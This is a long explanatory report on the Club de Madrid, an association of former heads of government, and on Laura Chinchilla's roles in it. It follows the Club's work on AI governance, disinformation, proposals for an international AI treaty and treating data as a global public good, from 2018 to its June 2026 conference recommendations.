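# Laura Chinchilla at the Club de Madrid and the Club's work on digital technology, AI and democracy

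## The Club de Madrid and Laura Chinchilla's offices in it

The Club de Madrid is a Madrid-based association of more than 130 democratic former presidents and prime ministers. It holds conferences, publishes recommendations and sends members to advise governments that ask for help. It usually works on democracy, development and international cooperation. Since at least 2019, when its main conference dealt with digital transformation, it has also worked on artificial intelligence (AI). This work focuses mainly on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and oversight that determine how companies and public bodies build and use AI.

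Laura Chinchilla, President of Costa Rica from 2010 to 2014, has been the Club's president since 1 January 2026. Before that, she spent about six years as one of its two vice-presidents and another two on its board, so she held office during much of the Club's earlier work on AI.

### Origin and membership

The Club grew out of the Conference on Democratic Transition and Consolidation, held in Madrid in October 2001. openDemocracy counted 34 present and former heads of state and government there, from 29 countries in Latin America, Asia, Africa and eastern Europe, many of them new democracies. *Adolfo Suárez, a legacy of extraordinary courage*, Club de Madrid's tribute to the former Spanish prime minister, gives the number as 35. The former leaders among them decided to found an organisation to continue the conference's initiatives. Its members held their first General Assembly on 26 October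 2002, where, according to Club de Madrid's *Democracy and I General Assembly*, they committed themselves to defending democratic institutions and supporting transitions to democracy.

The Club's members approved the revised legal charter now in force on 2 December 2024 (Club de Madrid, 2024). The charter gives the official name as World Leadership Alliance-Club de Madrid, which also appears in many of the Club's earlier documents. It describes the Club as an association under Spanish law with the tax status of a public-interest body.

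Full members must be democratically elected former heads of state or government with "undisputed democratic credentials". The board, or any three full members, can propose a candidate, and an absolute majority of the General Assembly must agree. The Club will not consider a candidate facing prosecution. It aims for a balance between old and recent democracies, and for diversity of region, politics and gender.

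Membership has grown a little in recent years. The Diplomat, a Spanish news site on foreign affairs, reported 124 members in spring 2024, and Club de Madrid's *A World Alliance For Democracy* (2026), an institutional brochure, gives 132 from 74 countries. The brochure lists some members who are still in politics, such as Alexander Stubb, President of Finland, and Hilda Heine, President of the Marshall Islands, who both returned to office in 2024. The Club also has honorary members, such as the former UN secretary-general Ban Ki-moon, and institutional members, currently Spain's foreign ministry, the regional government of Madrid and Madrid City Council. Honorary and institutional members may attend the assembly but not vote.

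### Who decides

The General Assembly is the Club's highest body. It consists of all full members, the secretary general and one representative from each of the two foundations that helped set up the Club, FRIDE (a Spanish foreign-policy foundation) and the Gorbachev Foundation of North America. It meets at least once a year, approves the plan of activities, the budget and the accounts, admits new members, and elects the president, the vice-presidents and the rest of the board.

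The Board of Directors meets at least twice a year and manages the association between assemblies. It drafts the strategies, yearly programmes and budgets that the assembly votes on. The board consists of the president, the two vice-presidents, the secretary general, the two foundations' representatives and other elected members. The English charter allows up to nine of these other members, but the Spanish statutes of Club de Madrid (2024), approved on the same day, allow six, as does the description in Club de Madrid's *Structure*. Board members are unpaid, though the Club reimburses their expenses and may give the president a lump sum for hers.

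The president legally represents the Club, convenes and chairs both bodies, breaks tied votes and signs documents. She can take urgent measures alone but must inform the board. Her term is three years, renewable once. The vice-presidents, who also serve three-year terms, support her and stand in when she is absent. The secretary general, María Elena Agüero, handles daily management and prepares the reports and proposals that go to the board. The charter requires the secretary general to be someone of international standing who could be regarded as a peer of the members but is not eligible to become one.

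A president of the Club therefore has considerable visibility and some influence over the agenda, but no authority to set the Club's policy alone, on AI or anything else. Assembly decisions do not require every member's consent, and a simple majority is enough for ordinary business. Twenty voting members, present or represented, make a quorum if they include the president and a vice-president (or the acting president).

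### Who pays

The Club is a small organisation funded by grants, donations and fees. Club de Madrid's *Independent audit report on the abbreviated annual accounts* (2022) identifies how the Club assigns grants and donations to particular years as a significant matter for the 2021 accounts, because a mistake could change the year's result. At the end of 2023, Club de Madrid reported equity of €1,854,841, which it described as enough to cover more than a year of fixed costs. Revenue had risen 30% that year, and the Ford Foundation had approved a two-year grant. Club de Madrid's *Finance*, a summary of the 2025 accounts, reports a surplus of €46,583.61 and equity above €2 million for the first time. It does not show each donor's share of the funding.

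According to Club de Madrid's *Partnerships*, financial partners "have a say in the design and implementation process" of the projects they support. Organisations pay a collaboration fee to have members speak at their events or help design them. Individuals, foundations and companies can also join the President's Circle, a donors' group with four tiers of benefits, which meets the board once a year.

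For the June 2026 conference, *Partners APD 26* lists the African financial group Equity Group Holdings, the Chinese company Kingold and the Gates Foundation first, followed by Madrid City Council and others. In its strategy for 2026 to 2028, Club de Madrid (2026) also names Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business and a large seller of AI services, as a partner for its work on democratic resilience, which covers most of its AI commitments. The strategy's list mixes donors with other kinds of partner, so it doesn't show that the company funds or shapes the AI work, but it is a reason to check who the partners were when reading any particular recommendation.

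### What former leaders can do

Members have access to presidents and prime ministers, whom they can meet as people who have done the same job, and the Club organises such conversations in private. It also sends members on missions when people in a country invite them. According to the strategy, they worked in Honduras, Guatemala, Armenia, Uganda and Cabo Verde between 2023 and 2025.

Their names also attract other people to the Club's events. Club de Madrid's *Programme* (2026), for the June conference, lists King Felipe VI of Spain in the opening ceremony and a video message from António Guterres, the UN secretary-general and a member of the Club. That conference was the year's Annual Policy Dialogue, the Club's main yearly event, at which members and outside experts discuss one theme. The Club then compiles the ideas into recommendations and uses them in its advocacy. A Policy Lab is a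 smaller working meeting, usually held with a partner, that ends in a report with recommendations. Many of the Club's meetings are what diplomats call Track 1.5, meaning that serving officials take part informally alongside people who hold no office.

Then there is the public voice of the members, in joint statements, newspaper articles and podcasts.

The activities in the Club's charter are meetings, publications, research, recommendations and advice, which it gives only at the request of the state concerned. The Club cannot pass a law on AI, fine a company or bind a government, including the governments of its members' countries. Stubb and Heine can act for their states as presidents, but the Club cannot instruct them.

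Influence of this kind works slowly and is hard to measure. The Club's best example concerns social policy. According to the strategy, its members proposed a second World Summit for Social Development and pressed the idea on governments and the UN from 2020 onwards. The summit took place in Doha in November 2025. The Club is judging its own effect here, and UN member states made the decision to hold the summit. Still, the example suggests that a proposal on AI from former leaders could succeed only if others took it up, which can take five years.

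### Chinchilla's offices

Chinchilla is a political scientist with a master's degree in public policy from Georgetown University. She served Costa Rica as minister of public security, a legislator, minister of justice and vice-president before becoming the first woman elected president there. Her Club de Madrid biography lists digital and open government among the causes she promoted in her political career. Digital government usually means delivering public services and records online, and open government means publishing official information and letting citizens take part in decisions. The biography names no law or programme under either heading, so it shows the direction of her policy but little about its results.

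Chinchilla came to the subject of digital technology through public administration and elections. She later chaired the Kofi Annan Commission on Elections and Democracy in the Digital Age, and she has led several election observation missions in the Americas.

Club de Madrid lists Chinchilla as vice-president from 2018 to 2023 and as an ordinary board member from 2024 to 2025. The Diplomat, however, reported that the Club unanimously elected Michelle Bachelet, the former President of Chile, on 3 April 2024 to succeed Chinchilla, who had completed two terms and would stay on the board. Two three-year terms counted from the start of 2018 would end with 2023, so both accounts could be right if the post was vacant for three months or if Chinchilla filled it until the vote, but neither account shows which happened.

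El Observador's *Laura Chinchilla fue electa presidenta del Club de Madrid* (2025) reported that she was elected president on 4 November 2025. The Club's board met and the Club held an extraordinary assembly the same week. Chinchilla succeeded Danilo Türk, a former President of Slovenia, who held the post from January 2020 to the end of 2025. The Club's 2026 brochure still lists Türk as president, evidently a leftover from an earlier edition. If Chinchilla serves her full first term, it will end at the close of 2028, the last year of the Club's current strategy.

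That strategy appeared under Chinchilla's presidency but should not count as her programme. In her foreword she describes it as the result of a period of reflection under Türk, and its three priorities came out of a consultation of the members. She sat on the board in those years, and the board drafts strategies for the assembly, so she presumably had a part in it, though the document does not show how large a part.

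### Whose views a text expresses

The same difficulty applies to everything the Club has published on AI. These texts fall into four kinds, which differ in who can be held to their contents.

Chinchilla's own statements are the speeches, articles, interviews, posts and forewords that carry her name. For example, she wrote on X on 5 November 2025 that the Club's work becomes indispensable when democracy retreats and multilateralism comes under attack. A reader can take that as her opinion, since she chose to put her name to it. However, the president is the Club's legal representative, so what she writes in that role may follow a line the members have already agreed.

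Members also adopt texts jointly, as declarations or as the proposals that follow an Annual Policy Dialogue. These carry more weight as the Club's position but are weaker evidence of what any one member thinks. The Club is non-partisan, and its members include political opponents such as José María Aznar and José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, who led Spain one after the other for rival parties. A text they all accept is likely to be a compromise, and the final wording does not show whether Chinchilla agreed with every line or gave way on some. The charter also contains no special procedure for declarations, so the phrase "the members" does not by itself show how many took part.

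Experts write the background papers and many of the reports. According to its strategy, the Club "is not a think tank" and develops such material with specialised organisations, drawing on contributions from its members. The arguments are primarily those of the experts who write them. The Club publishes a paper because it considers the contents worth discussing, but publication does not commit the president or the other members to each recommendation.

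Individual members also speak for themselves, at the Club's events and elsewhere. Former leaders Jorge Quiroga of Bolivia, Alfred Gusenbauer of Austria and Petre Roman of Romania were scheduled to discuss AI at the June 2026 conference. The programme put that session under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. An account of the session can therefore report the points made about AI, but can't attribute them to any of the three, let alone to Chinchilla.

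## Digital policy while Chinchilla was vice-president, 2018 to 2024

In these years the Club moved from concern about disinformation to calling for a global treaty on AI. According to its *Digitalisation and Good Governance*, the Club held a roundtable in Riga in 2018 on disinformation, online echo chambers and hate speech. It devoted its 2019 Annual Policy Dialogue to digital technology, then ran two Policy Labs on AI governance with a US partner, in 2020 and 2021. Chinchilla was a vice-president throughout, but the papers of the dialogue and the two Labs list her as a participant only in 2019, in the group on disinformation.

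### The 2019 dialogue

The Club organised "Digital Transformation and the Future of Democracy" with the IE School of Global and Public Affairs, part of a private Spanish university. It was held in Madrid on 21 and 22 October 2019, in the last months of Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga's presidency of the Club. The main donor was the Spanish telecommunications company Telefónica. Before the event, three working groups wrote background papers, which appear with the programme in Club de Madrid's *Digital Transformation and the Future of Democracy* (2019). Each paper carries a note that not every member of the group necessarily shares its ideas.

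Nicolas Miailhe, president of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, led the group on fundamental rights. Its members thought that AI does not in itself require new fundamental rights. They wanted governments to enforce the existing ones better and to revise the list only if that proved insufficient. They thought the scrutiny of an automated decision system should depend on how many people it affects, whether they can realistically get redress, how badly it could disadvantage them and how much power its operator has. A system that runs a production line would therefore need less scrutiny than one that a credit agency or a public authority uses to judge people.

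Maciej Kuziemski, of IE's Center for the Governance of Change, led the group on the data economy and the social contract (what citizens, companies and the state owe one another). The group wanted faster work at the OECD on taxing digital companies, more active competition authorities and a right for users to move their data between firms in real time. It also recommended impact assessments for the automated systems that public agencies use, and binding global standards against microtargeting in political campaigns (aiming different messages at narrow groups on the basis of personal data). The group included employees of Telefónica and the bank BBVA, both partners of the event. The tax and data proposals would fall mostly on large American platforms, with which telephone companies and banks partly compete, so both sponsors had an interest in them. There are still good arguments for these measures,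 and the paper does not show who proposed what.

Chinchilla belonged to the group on trust and disinformation, led by George Tilesch of the polling company Ipsos. Its other members included Yves Leterme, a former Prime Minister of Belgium, the robotics professor Raja Chatila and staff of Mozilla and EU DisinfoLab. They blamed much of the damage on platforms that use AI to hold people's attention and sell advertising, because this favours extreme content and makes it easy to target particular people with falsehoods. Public opinion gave them little guidance on remedies. In one Ipsos survey, six in ten people accepted a temporary shutdown of social media during a crisis to stop misinformation, but six in ten also called such a shutdown unacceptable.

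The group's recommendations were the most detailed of the three. Platforms would have to label bots and advertisements clearly, and a dedicated regulator might check whether they applied their own moderation rules fairly. Election authorities, technology companies and intelligence agencies would have to join "war rooms" to share information about interference. Schools and adult education would teach people to judge media, data and AI. Public money would pay for fact-checking and non-profit discussion platforms, with as little government control as possible.

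Some of the other ideas are harder to defend. The group suggested that software could rank posts by their tone, and acknowledged that this might threaten free speech. It also raised the idea of compulsory identity checks for accounts whose political activity passed a certain level. Yet in the same paper it described social media as an outlet for people in countries without free speech, who often need anonymity to criticise their governments.

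These recommendations are the closest thing in the dialogue to a statement of Chinchilla's views, but she was one of a dozen members and the paper's disclaimer applies to her too. The programme listed her as a discussant in the group's first session, beside Aleksander Kwaśniewski, the former President of Poland, but does not record what she said.

The members' joint declaration, published in Club de Madrid's *Annual Policy Dialogue* (2019), is shorter and more general. In it they committed to a democratic approach to digital transformation, in particular to AI "and the problem of control it poses". They did not define the phrase. AI researchers use similar words for how people could keep control of systems more capable than themselves. But most of the declaration concerns personal data, automated decisions and technology companies that shape public debate without answering to voters, so the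 members may have meant democratic control over the industry. They also promised to treat the subject as a strategic priority, press leaders to act before problems arose and issue recommendations over the following months.

Rubén Campos, the Club's programmes coordinator, presented a first set of recommendations at a meeting in Helsinki on 12 December 2019. Club de Madrid (2019) lists four areas for action: an international bill of digital rights, a review of digital legislation, voluntary action, and education. Campos also presented seven measures against disinformation. The Club names three of them (empowering digital citizens, "rewiring" the media and protecting elections), and all three are headings from the paper by Chinchilla's group, so that group's work reached the Club's public recommendations. The bill of rights fits less well with the view of Miailhe's group, which had seen no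 need for new fundamental rights, although such a bill could simply restate existing rights for digital settings.

### The Social Contract for the AI Age

The Club had planned a Policy Lab in Boston for April 2020, but because of the pandemic it took place online from 16 to 18 September, under the Club's new president, Danilo Türk. The partner was the Boston Global Forum, a think tank co-founded by Michael Dukakis, the former governor of Massachusetts and Democratic presidential candidate. Boston Global Forum's *The Social Contract for the Age AI was officially launched* (2020) reports that Thomas Patterson, a Harvard professor on the Forum's board, presented the Forum's "Social Contract for the AI Age" on the first day. Chinchilla does not appear in the final report, Club de Madrid and Boston Global Forum's *Transatlantic Approaches on Digital Governance* (2020).

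Under the Social Contract, governments would protect citizens in the digital domain, answer to them for government use of AI and promote a "Democratic Alliance for Digital Governance". Developers, including companies, would follow a code of ethics. Nazli Choucri, a political scientist at MIT who explained the text at the Lab, added that people must be able to understand the hidden features of AI systems. Citizens would gain control of data through their communities, but would also have to learn how data works and follow a code for AI users. The two organisations wanted the UN and the OECD to recognise the contract. They also wanted to try out its rules in a virtual "AIWS City" (for AI World Society, a Forum project) with its own digital currency.

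The contract also calls for a system to monitor and evaluate governments, companies and individuals. Proposals to monitor governments and companies are common. But the report sets no limits on monitoring individuals, even though the text is meant to protect people from surveillance. It leaves open who would run the system, what it would record and how a person could object.

The report compares the Social Contract to TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data over the internet. Networks of very different design can work together without a central operator because they all follow these rules. The contract is meant to provide shared norms and values in the same way, so that governments and companies under different laws have a common basis for dealing with one another.

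The comparison with TCP/IP makes the aim clear but doesn't explain why anyone would comply. A computer has to follow TCP/IP to connect to the rest of the internet, but a government that ignores a norm on surveillance can go on trading and negotiating much as before. TCP/IP also works regardless of what the packets contain, while the Social Contract deals with contested matters such as justice and control of data. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of TCP/IP, spoke at the Lab, but the report includes only his general remarks on the benefits of AI and the need to curb abuses.

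The concluding session called on the Club's members and other world leaders to endorse the contract, but this does not mean the members adopted it. In the report's concluding remarks, the Club pledged to keep working with the Forum on the contract and to support a UN convention on AI, which would grow out of the Secretary-General's existing plan for digital cooperation. Paul Nemitz, a senior adviser on justice at the European Commission, warned at the Lab that global enforcement through the UN was a noble hope with few precedents, but a year later he argued in writing for a treaty.

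### The 2021 argument for a treaty

The second Policy Lab, "Fundamental Rights in AI & Digital Societies", met online from 7 to 9 September 2021. Chinchilla's name is not in the agenda or the lists of participants. Türk, who was still president, sat on the sub-committee on an international legal framework. Nemitz led the sub-committee and signed its issues paper, *The elements & process for an international legal framework* (Club de Madrid and Boston Global Forum, 2021), as his personal opinion.

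He began with the reasons AI is a global risk. It may come to surpass people in every kind of intelligence and escape their control. Companies deliver it across borders through the internet, and states and firms can use it in almost any field, which gives great power to whoever controls it. It can also run machines that cross borders, including weapons. His last, less familiar reason was that AI often just optimises for a goal somebody has set, and the losses to everyone else can be large and hard to see. For instance, a system that serves a company's owners may seriously harm the company's workers.

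Nemitz argued against relying on ethics codes. He counted more than 80 of them, which overlapped in their principles but differed in important details. Some companies had set up internal bodies to apply their codes and then abandoned them. A company that ignores a voluntary code can also gain an advantage over those that follow it, which had begun to worry businesses. His main objection was that the codes lack democratic legitimacy and nobody can enforce them. He applied the same criticism to the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, which governments had agreed without ratification by parliaments. He still thought the codes useful for identifying the problems that a law should address. The argument against relying on them was a clear change from 2019, when the Club had listed voluntary action among its four priorities.

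National law can be binding, but only within a country's borders. In Nemitz's view, no country can be sure of controlling AI that others build and use elsewhere, so states need rules and institutions to help each other keep control. Great powers and small states would have to join. A treaty could bind companies directly or oblige each state to enforce the rules against companies under its jurisdiction. Either way, he noted, enforcement would depend on states.

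Nemitz thought agreement was possible because governments had already converged on principles. The United States had dropped its initial opposition to the OECD text, and representatives of UNESCO's member states had agreed on a draft recommendation in July 2021. This is the weakest step in his argument, because he had just dismissed such texts as political appeals without legal force, and governments may have accepted them for that reason. He also argued that China and Russia share an interest in "governability", meaning the ability of states to go on governing. They probably do, but an authoritarian government can want firm control over AI to suppress rights. Nemitz offered governability only as a starting point for a broader agreement on rights, and did not explain how negotiators would get from one to the other.

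The treaty process would start with a mandate to explore whether states have a common interest in binding rules. Governments, researchers, companies and civil society would then exchange information on what AI can do and the problem of controlling it. The UN Secretary-General and a group of lead states would run the negotiations. Nemitz wanted two early agreements. The first would define the treaty's scope as human control, self-determination, human rights and the specific risks of systems that learn from data. The second would commit the parties to institutions for reporting, decisions, disputes and enforcement, in some cases directly against companies. He suggested the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and the treaties connected with the International Atomic Energy Agency as models.

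He also raised a possible enforcement role for the UN Security Council. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have a veto there, so the Council could hardly act against either.

### Obstacles and the draft accord

The Lab's other papers were less hopeful. *Transatlantic approaches to protect fundamental rights in AI & digital spaces* (Choquette and Jones, 2021) examined whether the EU and the United States could lead the way to a global accord. Véronique Choquette worked for the Club, and Jerry Jones was an executive at the data company LiveRamp and an adviser to the Club. They found the two sides' approaches different but mostly compatible. The EU treated AI mainly as a matter of rights at home, and the United States as a matter of strategy and military power. The EU and the United States differed more seriously over ownership of data, because the EU wanted individuals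 to control their data while US law let them sign it away to companies.

Choquette and Jones proposed modest first steps, such as a common definition of high-risk AI and mutual recognition of certificates. But they expected American business to resist comprehensive regulation and considered cooperation on autonomous weapons highly unlikely. They concluded that even a successful transatlantic alliance "may not have enough horsepower to pull the train". They saw the real test as creating a forum that included rivals, which they thought unlikely to happen soon.

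The organisers included some of this caution in their final report, Club de Madrid and Boston Global Forum's *Fundamental Rights in AI & Digital Societies* (2021). They conceded that geopolitics could block an agreement, that countries' values differ and that it is hard to write rules for technologies nobody uses yet. They recommended small steps on problems that national law can't solve alone, beginning with the transatlantic partners. They wrote that regulation should depend on the level of risk, with safeguards before a system goes into use and audits afterwards, and that operators should be able to explain how the system reaches its decisions. The report also supported the proposal for a Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in 2024.

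An annex contains a draft framework for an "AI International Accord". Governments would carry out internationally agreed AI policies and educate their citizens about the technology. Companies would open their systems to independent audits and accept common rules on data ownership, with penalties for breaking them. Individuals would have a right to digital education and to a say in AI policy, and a duty not to spread malware or misinformation. The draft is inconsistent on enforcement. It includes these penalties and a system of sanctions that business would support, but according to its closing pages, punishments do not work and many technology firms are larger than most countries.

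NovaWorld Phan Thiet, a project of the Vietnamese property company Novaland, supported the Lab and, according to the final report, was developing the AIWS City. The report's conclusions recommend that city as a practical model for balancing free speech with a common truth. The sponsor's stake in the city is a reason to doubt that recommendation, though it doesn't discredit the rest of the report.

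### What came of the proposals

The Global Alliance for Digital Governance was the new organisation that came out of the Lab. Boston Global Forum's *Global Alliance for Digital Governance official launched and discussed* (2021) presents it as a way to connect think tanks, experts and citizens without waiting for governments to act. The draft accord would have given a body of almost the same name a much larger role, as the global authority enforcing the agreement. The Alliance's first plan, about a week later, was to draw up a global law and accord on AI. Boston Global Forum's *GADG begins with Global Law and Accord in AI and Digital spheres* (2021) lists the G7 governments, the European Commission and the UN among the "resources" for this work, but that does not show that any of them had agreed to take part. States have not concluded the accord, so the Alliance has had no agreement to enforce.

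The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, in May 2024, shortly after Chinchilla's vice-presidency ended. Preparatory work on the treaty was already under way when the Policy Labs met, and Gregor Strojin, who chaired the committee responsible, took part in the 2021 Lab. Nemitz had cited this work as an inspiration, so at least some of the influence ran from the Council to the Club's project.

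The convention meets a good part of his demand. It binds the states that ratify it, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and is open to countries outside Europe. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day, in September 2024, but China and Russia did not, so it lacked the universal reach that Nemitz considered essential. It also excludes national defence, does not oblige states to apply it to national security activities, and leaves them considerable freedom in dealing with private companies. The parties report to a conference of their representatives and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. No international body can act directly against a company, and the risk of AI escaping human control, with which Nemitz began, is not the convention's main subject.

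The Club itself returned to digital technology in "Rethinking Democracy", its Annual Policy Dialogue of 27 to 29 October 2021, with Türk still its president. The organisers of the September Lab had announced that the dialogue would consider how to reconcile truth, trust and freedom when digital platforms increasingly shape public information. In his messages to the meeting, Türk described the risks and opportunities of digital transformation for fundamental rights as one of the existential challenges of the time (Boston Global Forum, *Key messages of Club de Madrid President Danilo Turk*, 2021). The concluding document (Club de Madrid, 2021) is a joint text of the members, not a statement of Chinchilla's own views.

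### The Kofi Annan Commission

Chinchilla did her most prominent work on digital technology in these years outside the Club, as chair of the Commission on Elections and Democracy in the Digital Age, which former UN secretary-general Kofi Annan convened in 2018. *Protecting Electoral Integrity in the Digital Age*, the Commission's January 2020 report, called on governments to update their political advertising rules for the internet and to make large platforms share data with independent researchers. It called on platforms to disclose more about political advertisements and to build early-warning systems for disinformation and violence around elections. It also called for an international convention on foreign interference in elections. Several of these ideas resemble those of her 2019 working group at the Club, but as chair she was far more directly responsible for the Commission's report.

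## January to June 2026: her priorities and the Club's proposals on AI and data

Chinchilla began her presidency with two priorities, democracy and multilateral cooperation (states acting together through shared rules and bodies such as the UN), and digital technology came under both. She presented her plans to a small group of journalists at the Club's headquarters on 14 January 2026. Club de Madrid's *Laura Chinchilla meets with the press in Madrid* lists political polarisation, disinformation and the impact of technology on democratic processes among the subjects they discussed. It is a summary without quotations and does not describe what she wanted to do about technology.

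On the same visit she gave interviews to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE and the news agencies Europa Press and Xinhua. In Europa Press' *Chinchilla defiende la "diplomacia en la sombra" del Club de Madrid* (2026), she defends "shadow diplomacy", in which former leaders use their contacts with governments and activists to influence democratic processes. The article does not discuss technology. Xinhua's *Entrevista* (2026) reports her view that Global South countries need to coordinate their policies more closely, and that the multilateral system has been useful but now struggles to be effective.

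Her fullest statement came in June in *Laura Chinchilla Miranda, Former President of Costa Rica* (Lilienström, 2026), an interview with the founder of the Faces of Democracy initiative. She names disinformation as one of the continuing causes of democratic decline, along with polarisation, distrust of institutions, inequality and populism. She also wants new ways to protect and finance global public goods, including "digital governance", climate stability, health, and peace and security. AI comes up only in a joke about ChatGPT. The Club's detailed proposals on AI from these months are in texts by its members and experts, and her own statements support at most their general direction.

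### The letter on European digital law

In February the Club took part in a session with the technology centre Eurecat at the Cassandra Conference in Barcelona. According to Club de Madrid's *Cassandra Conference 2026* (2026), the former Tunisian prime minister Mehdi Jomaa joined a panel there on climate, water and gender equality, not digital policy.

On 2 February, Club de Madrid (2026) sent a letter about digital rules to Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission. Twenty-one former leaders and two other people from the Club signed it. Chinchilla's name is on the letterhead but not among the signatures, so the letter is not evidence of her own view.

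The signatories objected to US threats to impose tariffs and financial sanctions on European states that enforce EU law against US technology firms. They urged the Commission to activate the Anti-Coercion Instrument, an EU law that allows countermeasures, such as trade restrictions, when a foreign government uses economic pressure to change European decisions. They thought the rules for platforms defended democracy, because algorithms that choose what people see could help authoritarians into office.

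Their principle is sound, since a law that a foreign government can suspend by threatening tariffs gives voters little protection. Their practical argument is weaker. They claimed that firm enforcement reduces American demands, but their only evidence was a fairly cautious US response to a fine on Google. They also acknowledged that Washington had not imposed the sanctions. The Commission can't activate the instrument alone, because the member states must first agree that coercion has occurred.

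### The June dialogue and its theme

The Club had chosen the theme of its 2026 Annual Policy Dialogue before Chinchilla took office. It announced the theme after the Imperial Springs International Forum, a meeting in Guangzhou that it founded in 2014 with Chinese public bodies and an Australian-Chinese friendship association. Club de Madrid's *Global Leaders Call for Renewed Multilateralism and Joint Solutions at ISIF 2025* (2025) reports that participants at the December 2025 forum saw global public goods as a subject that could unite divided countries. They also called for compatible AI standards, shared safety principles and measures against technological fragmentation. Türk was still president and closed the forum, but Chinchilla had won the presidency a month earlier and sat on the board, so she may have had a say in the theme.

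The dialogue, "Governing and Delivering Global Public Goods in a Fragmented World", took place in Madrid on 23 and 24 June. Twenty-six former leaders from 25 countries attended, according to Web Release's *Annual Policy Dialogue 2026* (2026). Chinchilla spoke at the opening and the close, where she argued that citizens will keep trusting institutions only if those institutions deliver results.

AI shared one of six smaller sessions with digital public infrastructure and had no plenary session. At that smaller session, Club de Madrid asked which safeguards, regulations and forms of democratic oversight would keep such systems inclusive and accountable. Besides the three former leaders, the programme listed a researcher from Research ICT Africa, a consultant from Ernst & Young and the head of the company Orchestro.AI.

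### Why data and AI appear beside health and water

Economists traditionally call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. A stable climate qualifies, but drinking water, vaccines and most digital services do not. Club de Madrid's *Governing Global Public Goods* (2026), a policy brief for the conference, therefore defines global public goods more broadly, as goods, services or policies whose benefits cross borders and which markets and individual states provide too little of. George Papandreou, a former Prime Minister of Greece, and Francesco Saraceno, an economist at the French university Sciences Po, wrote the brief after discussions in a working group. The Club's members adopted nearly the same definition.

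The Club groups data and AI with health and water because people receive all these services locally but depend on systems that no country has enough reason to pay for alone. Hospitals need early warning of outbreaks abroad, river towns need measurements from countries upstream, and digital services need common standards and rules for data that cross borders. The Club's experts also saw a few powerful actors controlling access to water and digital services.

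AI fits the definition less well than disease surveillance does. Companies invest enormous sums in AI, so the market hardly supplies too little of it overall, but it may well supply too little independent oversight, public access to data, and technology suited to poorer countries. Chinchilla's term "digital governance" is more precise because governance is the good in short supply.

Digital public infrastructure means shared digital systems on which other services depend. The OECD's *Digital public infrastructure for digital governments* lists digital identity, payments, data sharing, digital post and core government registers as the main components. One example is India's Unified Payments Interface, which a state-owned organisation developed in 2016 for instant payments by mobile phone, according to Chatham House. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Building Open Digital States* defines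 digital public goods, by contrast, as open-source software, open data, open AI systems and open content that meet the Alliance's standard. For example, a free software package for managing identities can be a digital public good, and the national identity system a government builds with it is digital public infrastructure.

### The argument about unaccountable power

Papandreou and Saraceno see the troubles of democracy and international cooperation as one problem. Capital, data and AI operate across borders, while voters can hold only their own governments to account. The owners of large platforms can gather people's data, shape what they see and use their wealth to influence politics. Citizens see people they never chose making decisions about their lives, and lose trust in institutions that can't respond. Governments lose trust in each other in a similar way. Each becomes less willing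 to pay for shared goods or accept common rules because it expects others to take advantage, and the resulting failures reduce trust further.

The brief also describes the opposite path, in which an authoritarian leader first captures the state and then takes over economic and technological power. Moving control of data from companies to a government would therefore not be enough, because someone would still have to hold the government to account.

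The brief offers little evidence for its claims about technology. Its discussion of platforms cites no research on how they affect trust or elections. The failures of cooperation it describes include three that governments caused: the American block on new judges at the World Trade Organization, the underfunding of the World Health Organization and the paralysis of the UN Security Council. These cases show that powerful states can escape common rules but do little to show that technology companies weaken cooperation between states.

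Papandreou and Saraceno want global institutions to set common norms, regional bodies and coalitions of willing countries to organise much of the work, and local authorities to deliver the services. Their model for enforcement is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It combined money and technical help for poorer countries with trade sanctions against countries that stayed out, and the number of parties grew from 46 to 198.

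### Data as the foundational public good

The conference's digital case study applies the theory to data. Club de Madrid's *Governing and Delivering Global Public Goods in a Fragmented World* (2026) summarises the study's central claim that data is the foundational public good of the digital economy, while open standards and interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together) are means of protecting it. This differs from the common view that openness is itself the public good. A country with open-source identity software still lacks control of its data if a contractor controls the database.

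The case study warns of private enclosure, in which a company gains exclusive control over data or systems that could serve the public. Its main remedies are democratically accountable institutions, stable public funding and shared regional infrastructure. A small country may be unable to afford its own data centres or negotiate with a global supplier, but a group of countries could share the costs and set common terms. Papandreou and Saraceno report that the case study also proposes a Digital Economy Solidarity Levy to help pay for this. They repeat its warning that corporate and technical interests already have a strong hold on the coalition promoting digital public infrastructure, so civil society, universities and local communities need to counterbalance them.

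One difficulty with calling data a public good is that some of it is private. Many people can use the same health record without using it up, but its owner may have good reasons not to share it. Public benefit can justify sharing some data, such as anonymous counts of infections, without giving anyone a claim to the individual records behind them.

### The members' recommendations

Club de Madrid's *2026 Annual Policy Dialogue Concluding Document* (2026) contains 21 recommendations from its members. The main one on technology, recommendation 4, encourages governments and multilateral institutions to govern AI, data systems and digital public infrastructure in ways that protect people's rights, keep public information reliable, let people hold those in charge to account and make data benefit the public. Governments would have to address the concentration of technological power, oversee major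 platforms more strictly and prevent "the private enclosure of data and digital commons". Under the recommendation, systems should also remain open, interoperable, secure and accountable.

In Recommendation 16, the members propose "sectoral delivery compacts" to carry out promises governments have already made. These agreements would divide tasks between global, regional, national and local bodies, match funding to those tasks and set public indicators of progress. For digital infrastructure and AI, part (c) lists accountable data governance, interoperable standards, protection of rights, sustainable financing, "sovereign agency" and democratic oversight. The members do not define sovereign agency, but it seems to mean a country's practical ability to run its digital systems on its own terms. The researcher Emrys Schoemaker, who was due to chair the AI session, describes a similar aim for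 digital public infrastructure, which is to give states real authority over technology they would otherwise leave to foreign commercial suppliers.

In recommendation 17 the members call for open data and transparent methods, with respect for privacy. They cite satellite observation of the Earth as data infrastructure that is itself a global public good, because it allows independent checks on whether states keep their climate commitments. This is a fairly easy case, since satellite images of forests raise far fewer privacy problems than medical or identity data. The members do not explain how to balance openness and privacy for those more sensitive kinds of data.

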